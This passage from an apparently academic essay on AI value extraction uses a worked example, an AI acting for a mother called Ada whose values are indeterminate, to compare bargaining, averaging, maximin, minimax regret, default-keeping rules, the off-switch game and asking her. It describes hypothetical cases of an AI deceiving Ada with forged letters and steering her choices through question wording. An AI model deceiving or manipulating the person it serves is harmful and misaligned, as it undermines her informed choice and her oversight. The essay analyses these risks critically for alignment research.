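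The second and third rows differ only in whether A counts. One reason for leaving it out, given by Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, is that no one would choose an option when another is better on every theory, so it shouldn't affect the choice among the others. That is sensible, but leaving out A raises the starting score for signs from 40 to 50. E then gains only 10 points on the signs interpretation, and adding a one-in-six chance of forged letters raises the product from 42,250 to about 48,900.

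The last row starts from the lottery that Randomize would hold. E isn't acceptable there, because it scores 60 for signs and the lottery scores 70. Every option except D scores 60 or less for signs, so if D has probability *q*, the expected score is at most 60 + 40*q*. To reach 70, *q* must be at least one-quarter, so any agreement includes a serious risk that the AI will deceive Ada while her daughter's life falls apart.

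Kaczmarek and colleagues propose much the same starting point for choices between separate options. Each theory gets a lottery ticket with a chance of deciding what happens, and the theories can make deals before the draw. They disagree about whether the person should then carry out the lottery, since someone with 10 percent credence that they should push a man in front of a trolley might end up pushing him. As an alternative, they suggest taking the option that the deal makes most likely. Similarly, Newberry and Ord have the delegates believe that a lottery will decide the vote, but the option with the most votes wins.

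For Ada, this gives E for certain, which is much better than the lottery. But E scores 60 for signs, and the deal was acceptable on that interpretation only because it promised more than 70. The delegates are imaginary, so tricking them harms nobody, but the designers can no longer defend the result by saying that all the parties would have agreed to it.

Leaving Ada's family alone looks like the most natural disagreement point, and it keeps the letters out, but it gives a veto to any interpretation on which Ada prefers the status quo. If we add the one on which she wants nothing to change, the only acceptable agreement is A with certainty. Reducing its exponent to one in a thousand wouldn't help, because even a party with little weight must be no worse off than at the disagreement point. If the disagreement point is instead a random choice among four favourites, this interpretation is guaranteed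 only a one-in-four chance of A.

A weak starting position can also cancel the advantage of a large weight. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that a theory with 1 percent credence can determine the outcome if failure to agree would be disastrous according to the other theory but make almost no difference according to the first. It may be possible to avoid choosing a starting point. Vartiainen (2006), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, extends Nash's conditions to two-party problems without one and determines the solution and a reference point together, but Ada's problem has three parties.

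### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed the best-known rival to Nash's rule in 1975. It compares each party's gain with the most that party could have gained in any acceptable agreement, and makes the smallest of these shares as large as possible. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions*, describes each rule as the only one that satisfies the other basic requirements plus one particular condition. The condition is independence of irrelevant alternatives for Nash's rule and monotonicity for Kalai and Smorodinsky's, which roughly means that a party shouldn't lose out when the options improve in its favour.

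If the AI does nothing when there is no deal, an acceptable lottery could gain at most 50 for flourishing, about 44 for contentment and about 35 for signs. E provides 50, 56 and 57 percent of those amounts, respectively. The rule selects a lottery with a 96 percent chance of E and a 4 percent chance of B, which gives every interpretation at least 53 percent.

Suppose the demanding school closes, which removes option B. The most that flourishing could gain falls to the 25 points that E already provides, so the rule favors the other two interpretations more than before. The result is a lottery with about an 81 percent chance of E, 15 percent of C and 4 percent of D. Nash's rule still chooses E with certainty.

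This behaviour can make sense for people. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention a suggestion from Luce and Raiffa's 1957 book that a player's "levels of aspiration" may depend on the most the player could get. A worker whose best alternative job has disappeared might reasonably settle for less. But an interpretation has no aspirations, and it is hard to see why the closure of a school that the AI had only a 4 percent chance of choosing should lead it to risk forging letters. On this point, Nash's rule suits interpretations better.

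### Coin tosses and package deals

The compromise that scored 59 on all three interpretations gains 19 on each over doing nothing, so its product is 6,859. If the AI has to choose a single option, it picks this compromise, because B, C and D are all unacceptable. If lotteries are allowed, it picks the coin toss between B and C instead, because that has a product of 7,500. Bargaining then leads the AI to reject a tolerable compromise in favor of a gamble that leaves the girl either miserable or without her drive.

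Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this one of the main faults of the approach. Their example is a philanthropist, James, who is unsure whether helping poor people or helping animals matters more, and wants to divide his money between them. Nash's rule can support such a split. But if each theory values its own cause in proportion to the money spent, the rule rates tossing a suitably weighted coin and giving everything to one cause equally highly. They doubt that people who like splitting would be just as happy with the toss. The designers could ban lotteries, but Nash's proof depends on them. If we divide all the gains by 19 so that the compromise totals 3, the coin toss totals about 3.16, and the argument that worked for E fails.

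The results also depend on whether the parties bargain over decisions separately or all at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine that Jenny has to make two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give a million dollars to homeless people or to work on preventing human extinction. She is torn equally between two theories, with these scores for each combination:

| | Kill one | Let two die |
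|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction | 10 and −10 | 9 and 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9 and −9 | −10 and 10 |

If the theories bargain over each choice separately, Jenny tosses a coin for each, because every gain for one theory is a loss for the other. She has a one-in-four chance of killing someone and giving the money to homeless people, which scores −9 on both theories. If they bargain over both choices together, each theory concedes the choice that matters less by its own scoring, so Jenny lets the two die and funds the work on extinction, which scores 9 on both.

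No one can bargain over every decision in their life at once, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt worry that any smaller grouping would be arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the options should be the plans a person can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on both matters together, so she should. An AI with extracted utility functions is in a better position, since the functions rank whole worlds and it can compare much longer plans than Jenny can. But by this standard, its compromise could change as it became more capable, even if Ada had not changed.

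In a 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one form of averaging. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), calls it an open question which is better. For value extraction, averaging has the advantage of producing a utility function. Nash's rule only picks an option from a given set, and a lottery can have a higher Nash product than any of its outcomes. No fixed utility function behaves that way, because a lottery's expected utility never exceeds the utility of its best outcome.

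### Ku's centre of gravity

Ku's procedure already includes something like a parliament, since it uses a social welfare function to combine one person's simulated continuations. Ku calls this a "parliamentary procedure" in the discussion of *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*. Ku explains there that each simulation has to put the brain in particular circumstances, which have their own influence on it, and that the weight for agential identity is meant to correct for this. A standard that loses to others doesn't count as a distortion, and Ku compares it to a prima facie reason that other reasons overrule.

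We could try to combine interpretations with a similar function. A simple way to find a centre of gravity among them is to average each option's rank. The order is B, E, A, C, D on the flourishing interpretation and C, E, A, B, D on the contentment interpretation. On the signs interpretation, D comes first, C and E share second and third place, B is fourth and A is last. E's average rank is about 2.2 and C's is 2.5, so E wins.

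Both objections that a reader raised to Ku's compromise apply here. The first was that rankings don't show how strong preferences are. Ku agreed to rank lotteries as well, which would fix this within each interpretation, but averaging the scores would still require a common scale across interpretations. Nash's rule also needs lotteries, but not a common scale.

The second objection was that the compromise depends on how we divide the world into outcomes. Suppose a weaker mood treatment scores 18 for flourishing, 80 for contentment and 58 for signs, which is worse than C on every interpretation. Once we add it to the list, E and C tie with an average place of 2.5. If the treatment comes as a red or a blue pill and we list these as separate outcomes, E drops to about 2.8 and C wins, so the AI would medicate Ada's daughter because of how we listed a weaker drug. Ku took the division into outcomes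 as given, and Nash's rule makes this assumption less important. If the AI does nothing when there is no deal, neither pill changes the solution, because the pills only add combinations of gains worse than those already available.

Nash's rule seems more suitable for a short list of interpretations than for the enormous range of possible continuations, even with Ku's weights as exponents. Ku's procedure simulates every possible continuation, and some of those will probably prefer the disagreement point to any given change. One in which a stroke has left Ada hostile to all change could block every change, however little weight it had, whereas it would have almost no effect on a weighted average.

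### Does an interpretation deserve a share?

Ignoring an interpretation doesn't in itself wrong anyone, as we saw with scales, but accepting a one-in-four chance of forged letters could ruin a real girl's life. So why should the AI make concessions to the signs interpretation?

Bargaining is a strained image even for moral theories. Rethink Priorities, a research organization that has built a moral parliament as an online tool, notes in its guide *Metanormative Methods* that it can be odd to model a person as if each of her beliefs could control her actions independently. Bargaining more literally describes a charity whose staff disagree. It fits the interpretations of Ada's brain even less well than Kira's moral theories, because Kira at least takes each theory seriously, while Ada may never have considered any of the interpretations.

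The usual reply is that the parties are only a way of explaining a formula, which we should judge by the compromises it selects. I think this is right, but it removes one of the main reasons for accepting Nash's conditions. Nalebuff (2019) describes the view that negotiators would agree to the conditions because they are fair, and would then have to accept the solution that follows from them. Without negotiators, the designers need a different reason for each condition.

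Three of them are fairly easy to defend. Ada's scales are conventions, so the result shouldn't depend on them. An AI acting for her shouldn't pass over an option that is better on one interpretation and no worse on the others. And if E is the best compromise when a brutal boot camp is available, it is hard to see why it would stop being the best when the boot camp closes.

Symmetry is harder to justify, because the obvious argument for it is that people deserve equal treatment. The economist Mariotti replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives with a principle of distributive justice and still derives Nash's solution. Roughly, one distribution beats another if it gives everyone more than they would get from the other after some people swapped places. For example, gains of 5 and 7 beat gains of 6 and 4, because swapping the second pair gives 4 and 6, which is worse for both people. This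 is a strong argument when the parties are people, since it shouldn't matter which of them gets the larger amount. But applying it to interpretations assumes that they should count equally, which is what we wanted to show.

The best argument for symmetry is that Ada's interpretations are tied, so nothing in her brain favours one of them. The same argument supports equal weights in an average, and in both cases its weakness is that it depends on how we count the interpretations. Suppose we split the signs interpretation into four variants that agree about the five options. If the AI does nothing without a deal, Nash's rule replaces a certain E with a lottery that has a 9 percent chance of forged letters. That is much better than the equal average, which chose the letters outright. But if the AI instead picks randomly among the interpretations' favourites when there is no deal, D is now the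 favourite of four of the six. The starting score for signs rises from 70 to 85, so any agreement has to include at least a 62.5 percent chance of forgery.

The exponents in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version can fix this. Since *x*ᵃ*x*ᵇ = *x*ᵃ⁺ᵇ, two identical parties with exponents *a* and *b* have the same effect as one party with exponent *a* + *b*. If the four variants split the exponent of the original signs interpretation between them, the AI again chooses E for certain when the alternative is to do nothing. If the random draw uses the same shares, the minimum chance of forgery returns to one-quarter. But the designers have to know that the four are variants of one interpretation, and grouping interpretations into families was already a problem for averages.

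Even without duplicates, how much the signs interpretation gets depends mainly on the starting point. If the AI does nothing without a deal, the compromise raises that interpretation's score from 40 to 60, and Ada gets more good news because her daughter really is doing better. That concession is hard to object to. The forged letters enter the bargain only if the starting point sets the other interpretations' scores too low or already includes a chance of forgery. Rethink Priorities asks whether bargaining theories should be allowed to extort concessions from one another. Designers who start from the random draw build a threat into the rule, even though nobody in Ada's case has made one.

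## Cautious action and asking the person

Bargaining required a starting point and a share of bargaining power for each interpretation of Ada's brain. A designer who can't justify a choice of either could aim simply to avoid any option that is terrible on some interpretation. If too many options remain, the AI could ask Ada what she wants.

### Worst scores and largest shortfalls

Maximin, which picks the option with the best worst score, chose modest support (E) for Ada. *Minimax regret*, which goes back to Leonard Savage in 1951, looks at shortfalls instead. If *b*ᵢ is the highest score that any available option gets on interpretation *i*, the regret of option *x* on that interpretation is

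*r*ᵢ(*x*) = *b*ᵢ − *u*ᵢ(*x*),

and the rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) uses the same definition for a planner that faces several possible decision problems, which may differ in their rewards.

Minimax regret also chooses E on Ada's three interpretations. E's largest regret is 40 points, on the signs interpretation, where the forged letters (D) would have scored 100. The demanding school (B) has a regret of 70 on contentment, and the mood treatment (C) has one of 80 on flourishing. Both rules would also choose a compromise that the equal average did not, one that scored 59 on every interpretation.

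Either rule can favour a random choice between options over any one of them. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to planning for the worst case, gives an example with two actions and two possible reward functions. One function gives 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, and the other does the reverse. Each action has a worst case of 0, but a fair coin toss between them has an expected reward of one-half under either function. A system that scores each action separately by its lowest possible reward would not detect this advantage. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) describes a case where two answers both score 0 this way, so the system has no basis for picking a good one.

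If the AI may use lotteries for Ada, both rules choose forged letters with a 1-in-21 chance and E otherwise. This raises the worst expected score from 60 to about 61.9, because E scores slightly lower for signs than for flourishing or contentment. A designer who chose caution to prevent forged letters would also have to forbid lotteries.

### Acting only on a sure gain

A stricter rule starts from a default *d*, such as leaving the family alone (A). The AI departs from it only for an option *x* with

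*u*ᵢ(*x*) > *u*ᵢ(*d*) for every *i*.

If several options pass this test, the AI takes the one whose smallest gain is largest. If none passes, it keeps to the default. E passes while B, C and D fail, as in the bargain that started from A. The designers need a common scale to choose among several options that pass, but not to run the test.

The rule protects any default, even a bad one. Suppose Ada's daughter already attends the demanding school and the default is to keep her there. Switching to E would lose 35 points for flourishing, so she stays even if she is miserable. If an aunt is already sending Ada forged letters, the default scores 100 for signs, which no other option can improve on, so the AI lets the forgery continue.

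Researchers met the same problem when they tried to stop AI systems from causing side effects. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) penalizes an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than they would be under some baseline. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) penalizes any change, for better or worse, in how well the agent could achieve a set of auxiliary goals. It discusses three baselines. The most obvious is the starting state. The second is the state the world would have reached if the agent had never acted. With that baseline, an agent might rescue a vase, collect its reward and then dispose of the vase, because the vase would have been lost if the agent had never acted. The paper therefore favors the third baseline, which compares acting with doing nothing at each step.

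That still depends on what "not acting" leads to. The 2018 paper points out that an agent is not penalized for side effects that doing nothing would also cause. It suggests that something like following the road might be a better default, but says that this is hard to define independently of the task. For Ada, the baselines give different results after a year of tutoring. Her daughter's progress is a side effect if the baseline is a world where the AI never acted, but with a step-by-step baseline, cancelling the tutor might count as acting.

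*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses several evaluators to discourage an agent from departing from a default action. The evaluators don't have to agree on what is good, because the penalty counts any change in their scores, whether up or down. If we used Ada's three interpretations as the evaluators and added up the changes from A, B would get a penalty of 80, and E would get 70 even though all its changes are improvements. The penalty also has to be weighed against a main goal, which the designers don't have for Ada.

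### The non-interference interpretation

Suppose a fourth interpretation is admissible. It resembles the one on which Ada wants nothing in her life to change, but here the variable in her brain stands for her family not being interfered with. Schools and doctors mostly leave a family alone when the children are doing well, so in ordinary life nobody would notice this tie either. On this interpretation, A scores 100, E scores 10 because a tutor is a small intrusion compared with the others, and B, C and D score 0.

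| Option | Worst score, three interpretations | Worst score, all four | Largest regret, three interpretations | Largest regret, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: leave things as they are | 40 | **40** | 60 | **60** |
| B: demanding education | 30 | 0 | 70 | 100 |
| C: mood treatment | 20 | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| D: fabricated good news | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| E: modest support | **60** | 10 | **40** | 90 |

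Maximin again switches to A, and so does minimax regret, although the other three interpretations all rank A below E. The rule that requires a sure gain also stays with A, because E would lose 90 points on the new interpretation. E would have to score more than 40 for non-interference for maximin or minimax regret to return to it.

The cautious rules don't weight interpretations, so a barely admissible one counts as much as any other. Their result therefore depends heavily on exactly which interpretations are admissible. If non-interference beats its rivals only when compression gets a weight above 0.59, and the designers accept weights up to 0.6, then lowering that limit slightly would change whether the girl gets a tutor. A weighted average changes more gradually. With the other three interpretations weighted equally, it favours E as long as non-interference gets less than about 21 percent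 of the weight.

Lotteries weaken the result but don't eliminate it. With all four interpretations, both rules would choose A with a probability of about 47 percent, E with about 51 percent, and the forged letters with the remaining 2 or 3 percent.

### Scales, stakes and extra options

Maximin's choice can change when we add a constant to one interpretation's scores. If we add 50 to every non-interference score, E's worst score rises to 60 and maximin chooses E again. With the original three interpretations, if we subtract 70 from every signs score, maximin chooses the forged letters, because their worst score of 0 is then the highest.

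Adding a constant to all of an interpretation's scores doesn't affect minimax regret, because the constant cancels when we subtract one score from another, but changing the unit does. Halving the non-interference scores cuts E's largest regret from 90 to 45, so the rule chooses E. With only the original three interpretations, multiplying the signs scores by 4 makes the rule choose the forged letters, whose largest regret of 100 is then lower than E's 160. The designers therefore need a common scale for these rules, as they did for averaging.

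Minimax regret handles one kind of odd interpretation better than maximin does. Suppose we add a fourth interpretation to the original three, on which Ada is so gloomy that nothing pleases her much, with scores of 5 for A, 4 for E, 3 for B, 2 for C and 1 for D. Maximin then chooses A over E because of a single point. Minimax regret still chooses E, because no option falls more than 4 points short of the best one on the added interpretation.

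However, minimax regret depends on which options are available, including ones the AI would never choose. If the AI could also hire an actress to visit Ada every week as her daughter, while the real girl does even worse than under D, this might score −20 for flourishing, −20 for contentment and 170 for signs. E's regret for signs would then be 110, and the letters would have the smallest maximum regret, 100. The AI would therefore choose the letters, a simpler deception, because a more elaborate one was available. A more capable AI would probably find more such options.

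### Experiments with sets of candidate rewards

AI researchers have tested similar rules on systems that don't know what reward they should pursue. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence of what she wants, interpreted in light of the situations she had in mind. Its test world, Lavaland, is a grid of dirt, grass, targets and lava. The designer, Alice, wants her robot to reach the target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava, but she has only thought about maps without lava, so her written reward leaves it out. The robot infers which rewards she might have meant. Since no training map contains lava, many penalties for it fit what she wrote equally well.

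The robot then plans for the worst case over a sample of those rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on maps with 5 percent lava and counted how often the robot entered a lava square. A robot that took Alice's reward literally often entered lava. The cautious robot reliably avoided it when it had a separate indicator for each type of terrain. In a harder version, the cautious robot saw 50 numbers for each square and had no indicator for lava. It did about as well when Alice had defined her reward on those numbers, but much worse when she had defined it on the output of a terrain classifier trained without lava.

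The problem of defaults comes up in their appendix. If we set the features of one action to zero, the robot always takes that action unless another is better for every reward in the sample, which is the same as the sure-gain rule. The zero point is usually arbitrary, so they compared three reference points. The average features from the training map worked best, but they expect the right choice to depend on the situation. They also warn that the robot avoids unfamiliar good things, "like a giant pot of gold", as well as bad ones.

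More recent work applies these ideas to language models. Developers often train a language model to earn high scores from a reward model, which is trained to predict people's ratings. After enough training, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, minimize the largest regret over all rewards within a certain distance of the learned one. They scored the results with a separate "gold" reward model, which stands in for what people want. Their method reached a peak score of 1.43, compared with 1.27 and 1.20 for two standard training methods, GRPO and PPO. A method that maximized the worst-case reward reached 0.79.

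To see the gap, suppose two answers have estimated rewards of 1 and 0, and the errors in those estimates could add up to as much as 2. Choosing each answer half the time gives the best worst case, but it ignores the estimates. Minimax regret gives the first answer a probability of 75 percent, because the system would lose more on average by neglecting the answer that looks better. As the possible error grows, this probability also approaches 50 percent, so a wide enough set of candidates makes any estimate useless. Wang and colleagues can at least centre their set on a best guess, but none of Ada's interpretations is a better guess than the others.

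An easier source of candidates is an ensemble of reward models. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), researchers have tried using the ensemble's average score, its lowest score and a score that accounts for the members' uncertainty. Ensembles often cope better with errors, though they need more computing. But *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that models with different starting points or designs may still share errors. Similarly, a flaw in the procedure could give all the interpretations the same mistaken content, and the worst case over the whole set wouldn't reveal it.

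Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested regret differently, by training a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes. The cheese was nearly always in the top-left corner, so a mouse that just ran there did almost as well as one that looked for the cheese. With ordinary training, the mouse learned to look for the cheese only when about 10 percent of the training mazes had it somewhere else. Methods that favoured mazes with high regret needed 1 percent or less. The best of them calculated the highest possible score in each maze exactly, and it worked at every positive share tested, down to one maze in 100,000. But in a harder game with keys and chests, one method that had to estimate the highest possible score did worse than ordinary training. An AI acting for Ada would face the same difficulty, since it can't calculate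 regret unless it knows how much it could achieve on each interpretation.

All these experiments assume that a correct reward exists but is unknown. Alice wants the robot to keep off the lava, the mouse is supposed to find the cheese, and the gold model supplies the correct score. (Abdel Sadek and colleagues vary only the maze, not the goal.) The formulas can be applied to Ada because they require only a set of utility functions, but the experimental results don't carry over to her, because no single interpretation of her is the correct one we could use to check whether caution helped.

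### What the AI gains by deferring

A cautious AI can also let someone else choose. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a pessimistic agent that defers to a mentor whenever it loses confidence that it can earn close to the highest possible reward. The paper proves that the agent does nearly as well as the best available mentor in the long run, even though it defers less and less often.

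The standard argument for deferring comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide whether to switch it off. The action has some utility *U* for the human, and switching off has utility 0. The robot doesn't know *U*, but a rational human allows the action only if *U* isn't negative. The robot's advantage from waiting, compared with its next-best choice, is then the smaller of two amounts:

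- the average of *U* when it is positive, times the chance that it is positive
- the average loss when *U* is negative, times the chance that it is negative.

Suppose that exactly one of Ada's original three interpretations is correct and that she knows which. The AI gives each a one-in-three chance and proposes the school. Compared with leaving things alone, B would gain 60 if the flourishing interpretation is correct, lose 10 if contentment is, and gain 10 if signs is. Acting at once is therefore worth 20 on average. If the AI waits, Ada vetoes the school in the contentment case, and the average rises to about 23.3.

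The gain from waiting comes entirely from the link between her answer and her utility. If she vetoed proposals by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that when the human's choice doesn't depend on the utility, waiting is never better than the better of the other two choices. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) builds this link into its setup, where the utility is "unknown to R but known to H" (R is the robot and H is the human).

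If no fact favours one interpretation, Ada has nothing to report, and an AI with a fixed goal may do worse by asking her. Suppose the designers have given it the equal mixture, it expects Ada to name each interpretation with equal probability, and it must then carry out the option that ranks highest under the one she names. By the mixture's scores, that option would be worth 60, 60 or 33.3, an average of 51.1, while choosing E without asking is worth 63.3. The AI is certain of its goal, and in the off-switch game a robot that is certain of the human's utility should defer to her only if she is perfectly rational, which Ada isn't by the mixture's standards.

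*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) comes closer to Ada's situation, because its human may have several utility functions or find two options impossible to compare. The human sends the robot some of her preferences, and the robot then chooses between a new option, the status quo and deferring to her. If she has several utility functions, the robot can rank its choices only by dominance, and otherwise it remains undecided. In another version, she can't tell two options apart unless their utilities differ by more than some limit. If the robot already knows her utilities and they differ by no more than that limit, it does worse by deferring, because her answer amounts to "either" and the model deducts a small penalty for imprecision.

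They also ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy preferences and a single utility function. A robot that kept only its best estimate of that function never deferred. This result is a good reason to build AI systems that represent their uncertainty, but uncertainty about a hidden utility function can't give an AI a reason to ask when there is no hidden function.

### Asking for a decision

Ada may still be able to answer by making up her mind. If she decides that her daughter's flourishing matters most to her, it may be true from then on that she wants this, though it needn't have been true before. So an AI that chose E the week before didn't misread her, and her decision doesn't show that the contentment interpretation was a mistake.

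Ruth Chang argues in *Human in the Loop!* that machines should turn to people in what she calls hard choices, where neither option is better and they aren't equally good either. She gives the example of someone deciding between philosophy and law in an interview with Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper. Committing to philosophy gives that person a reason to be a philosopher that they didn't have before. People can also drift into an option without committing to it.

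Chang doesn't extend this to indeterminacy. She thinks that if a choice is indeterminate because a concept is vague, you may arbitrarily make the concept more precise, so a machine could toss a coin. But even if you may do this with your own concepts, it isn't obvious that you may do it with someone else's. Applying Williams's mind-making to Ada had the same problem. So there is a case for asking Ada even if either answer would be fine.

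The AI might save Ada the trouble of answering by predicting what she would say. Ku's procedure already simulates the ways a person might go on from here, and in some of them Ada will make a decision. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang thinks that a machine can predict how someone would commit, but that machine and human values will drift apart unless the person actually commits. One reason to agree is that Ada may decide differently after different conversations, so the simulations may give several answers. Asking her produces only one, which she can live with, argue about and take back.

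Asking the person has drawbacks too. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) objects to Chang's proposal, arguing that keeping a human in the loop often defeats the purpose of automating decisions and that arbitrary picking is sometimes fine. Regret seems a sensible way to decide when to ask. If some birthday present has only a small regret on every interpretation, the AI can buy it, but if even the best option has a regret of 40, as E does, the AI should ask.

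### Who decides, and who words the question

Ada's teenage daughter will have to attend the school or take the treatment, so it isn't obvious that Ada alone should decide. If the AI's task is to find out what Ada wants, her decision settles that, but her daughter also has a say in whether the AI should then medicate her. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) applies Chang's idea to groups with different interests and draws attention to who has, or wants, the power to resolve a hard choice. In Ada's case, that includes whoever writes the question she is asked.

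The AI may have most of this power. If Ada's view of the mood treatment depends on what she has just been talking about, an AI with a complete causal model of her brain would know this in advance. By choosing how to raise the subject, it would choose her answer, even if everything it said was true.

The AI might also have a motive to influence Ada's decision. In the off-switch game, the robot can't improve an action by getting the human to misjudge it, because her utility stays the same whatever she says. But if Ada's decision determines the AI's goal, some of the goals she could choose will be easier to satisfy than others. If the demanding school closes, for example, the best remaining option for flourishing is E, with a score of 65, while contentment and signs can still reach 100. An AI that maximized its score under whatever goal Ada gave it would gain 35 points by talking her out of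 flourishing.

The designers could instead score the AI by regret. Whatever Ada decides, the AI then gets a perfect result by choosing the best option still available, so it has no reason to prefer one answer. But forged letters take few resources, and a small saving could be enough to make an indifferent AI steer her towards them. If the designers measure regret against the options that were open before the school closed, flourishing loses 35 points again and the original motive returns. A general solution may not exist. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences an AI can influence, and finds that each one either risks undesirable influence or is too averse to risk.

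The conditions for a valid decision should therefore come from outside the AI. Someone other than the AI could write the questions and let Ada talk to other people before she answers. The designers could accept her answer only if she gives the same one under several fair wordings. An answer that changes with the wording is evidence that she hasn't made up her mind. Choosing a wording at random would prevent deliberate steering, but it would be close to choosing an interpretation at random and then getting Ada to approve it.

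Ada also needs to know what she is choosing between. If the AI explains that it could send her forged letters, they won't reassure her much when they arrive. Asking honestly therefore lowers D's score on the signs interpretation, and may rule D out. That seems a point in favour of asking. To keep D available, the AI would have to leave it out of the question or make her forget it, and then she wouldn't have made an informed decision.

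### Interpreting the reply

Suppose Ada says, "I want her to do well." This doesn't help, because "do well" could express the variable whose content is indeterminate. "I want her to flourish" is better, but on the contentment interpretation Ada might use "flourish" to mean little more than being happy.

Concrete questions are safer because most of Ada's vocabulary doesn't depend on the one variable that the three interpretations of Ada disagree about. Whichever interpretation we use, "the school on Mill Road" refers to the same school, and "even if she cries every Sunday night" means the same thing. If Ada chooses the school on those terms, the AI can tell that she prefers B to C without interpreting an abstract word.

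But Ada might also pick E, which isn't best on any of the three interpretations. Perhaps she has decided to care about all three to some degree, which would give her a new utility function. Or she may have chosen a tutor without settling anything else. In that case, the AI has permission to hire one, but it shouldn't assume that it now knows what to do about her daughter's career. The AI should treat an answer that Ada drifted into the same way.

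Unlike ordinary advisers, the designers could check whether Ada has really made a decision by scanning her brain again and rerunning the value-extraction procedure. If she has committed herself to her daughter's flourishing, she should now plan for it, notice different things and feel differently about the girl's unhappiness. The flourishing interpretation should then explain her brain better than the others. If all three interpretations still tie, she gave an answer without making a decision. The second scan can't show that she decided freely, though, because an AI that had successfully manipulated her would have changed her brain in the same way.

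### Keeping options open

Until Ada decides, the AI has to do something, and it could choose the action that keeps the most options open for her. Suppose she will decide in a year, and that year counts for a tenth of each total score. If the AI provides E for the year and then carries out her decision, the total is 96.5 if she settles on flourishing or contentment and 96 if she settles on signs. If she might also settle on non-interference, E scores 91 on that interpretation. Leaving things alone (A) for the year would score 100 on non-interference and 94 on the other three, so both cautious rules would now choose A for a year instead of indefinitely.

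These scores also give regret a clearer meaning. When no interpretation was correct, it was hard to say who lost anything if the AI fell 40 points short on one of them. But if Ada later makes one interpretation true of her, the regret on that interpretation measures how much she has lost, by her own standards, because of what the AI did earlier. An AI that keeps her options open limits this loss before it knows what she will decide, and it can do so without assuming that her decision is already in her brain.

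Waiting can remove options, however. If the school admits pupils only this September, a year's delay rules it out, and the most Ada could get by settling on flourishing falls from 100 to 65. The AI could pay to hold a place, though this would leave Ada slightly worse off under the other interpretations. The mood treatment, by contrast, can start later but may be impossible to reverse. An AI that avoided only irreversible actions would put off the treatment but miss the school's deadline. Ada might also die before deciding, or refuse to decide, so the designers would still need one of the other rules.

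## Whether an indeterminate target is dangerous

If Ada dies before making up her mind, the AI is left with a tie and a rule for handling it. How much harm that could do depends on four things that are easy to confuse:

- the *count*, which is how many admissible interpretations remain once we merge those with the same utility function
- the *everyday gap*, which is how far their utility functions differ over outcomes that people can bring about by themselves
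- the *extreme gap*, which is how far they differ over outcomes that only a powerful AI could bring about
- the *loss*, which is how much worse one interpretation does when the AI maximizes another.

Having many equally good interpretations can be harmless. If a hundred of them differed only by a few seconds in when Ada wants her daughter home at night, the choice among them would hardly ever change what an AI did. But two interpretations are enough for a disaster if one is the reverse of the other.

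A small everyday gap limits the loss as long as the AI sticks to everyday outcomes. Put two utility functions on a common scale, and suppose that no available option's scores on them differ by more than ε. If *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are the best options on interpretations *i* and *j*, then maximizing *u*ⱼ costs interpretation *i* at most 2ε:

*u*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) − *u*ᵢ(*x*ⱼ) ≤ [*u*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ) + ε] − [*u*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) − ε] ≤ 2ε.

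For Ada, the everyday options are leaving things alone (A) and modest support (E). Neither option's scores differ by more than 5 points across the three interpretations, so the loss can't exceed 10. The actual loss is 0, because E comes first on all three.

The other options change this completely. The forged letters (D) rank first on the signs interpretation and last on the other two, with scores 100 points apart. The limit of 2ε rises to 200, which is no protection on a scale that runs from 0 to 100. The actual losses are:

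| What the AI maximizes | Loss for flourishing | Loss for contentment | Loss for signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing (chooses B) | 0 | 70 | 50 |
| Contentment (chooses C) | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| Signs (chooses D) | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Whichever interpretation the AI maximizes, at least one other scores lower than it would have if the AI had done nothing. Someone who had watched Ada help with homework for ten years would have had no reason to expect this.

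But a large extreme gap doesn't always lead to a large loss. If a flood that destroyed the town scored −1,000 on one interpretation and −50 on another, the gap would be 950, but an AI that maximized either function would not cause the flood. The gap is dangerous only where one interpretation favours an outcome that is terrible on another.

### When a goal leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study an AI whose goal omits part of what someone values. They describe the world by *L* attributes, all of which a human cares about, and give a robot a goal that mentions only some of them. They assume that:

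- the human's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute
- resources are limited, so the robot eventually has to lower some attributes to raise others
- each attribute has a floor, below which it can't fall
- the robot's own score rises with every attribute in its goal, and the robot keeps improving that score until it is as high as possible.

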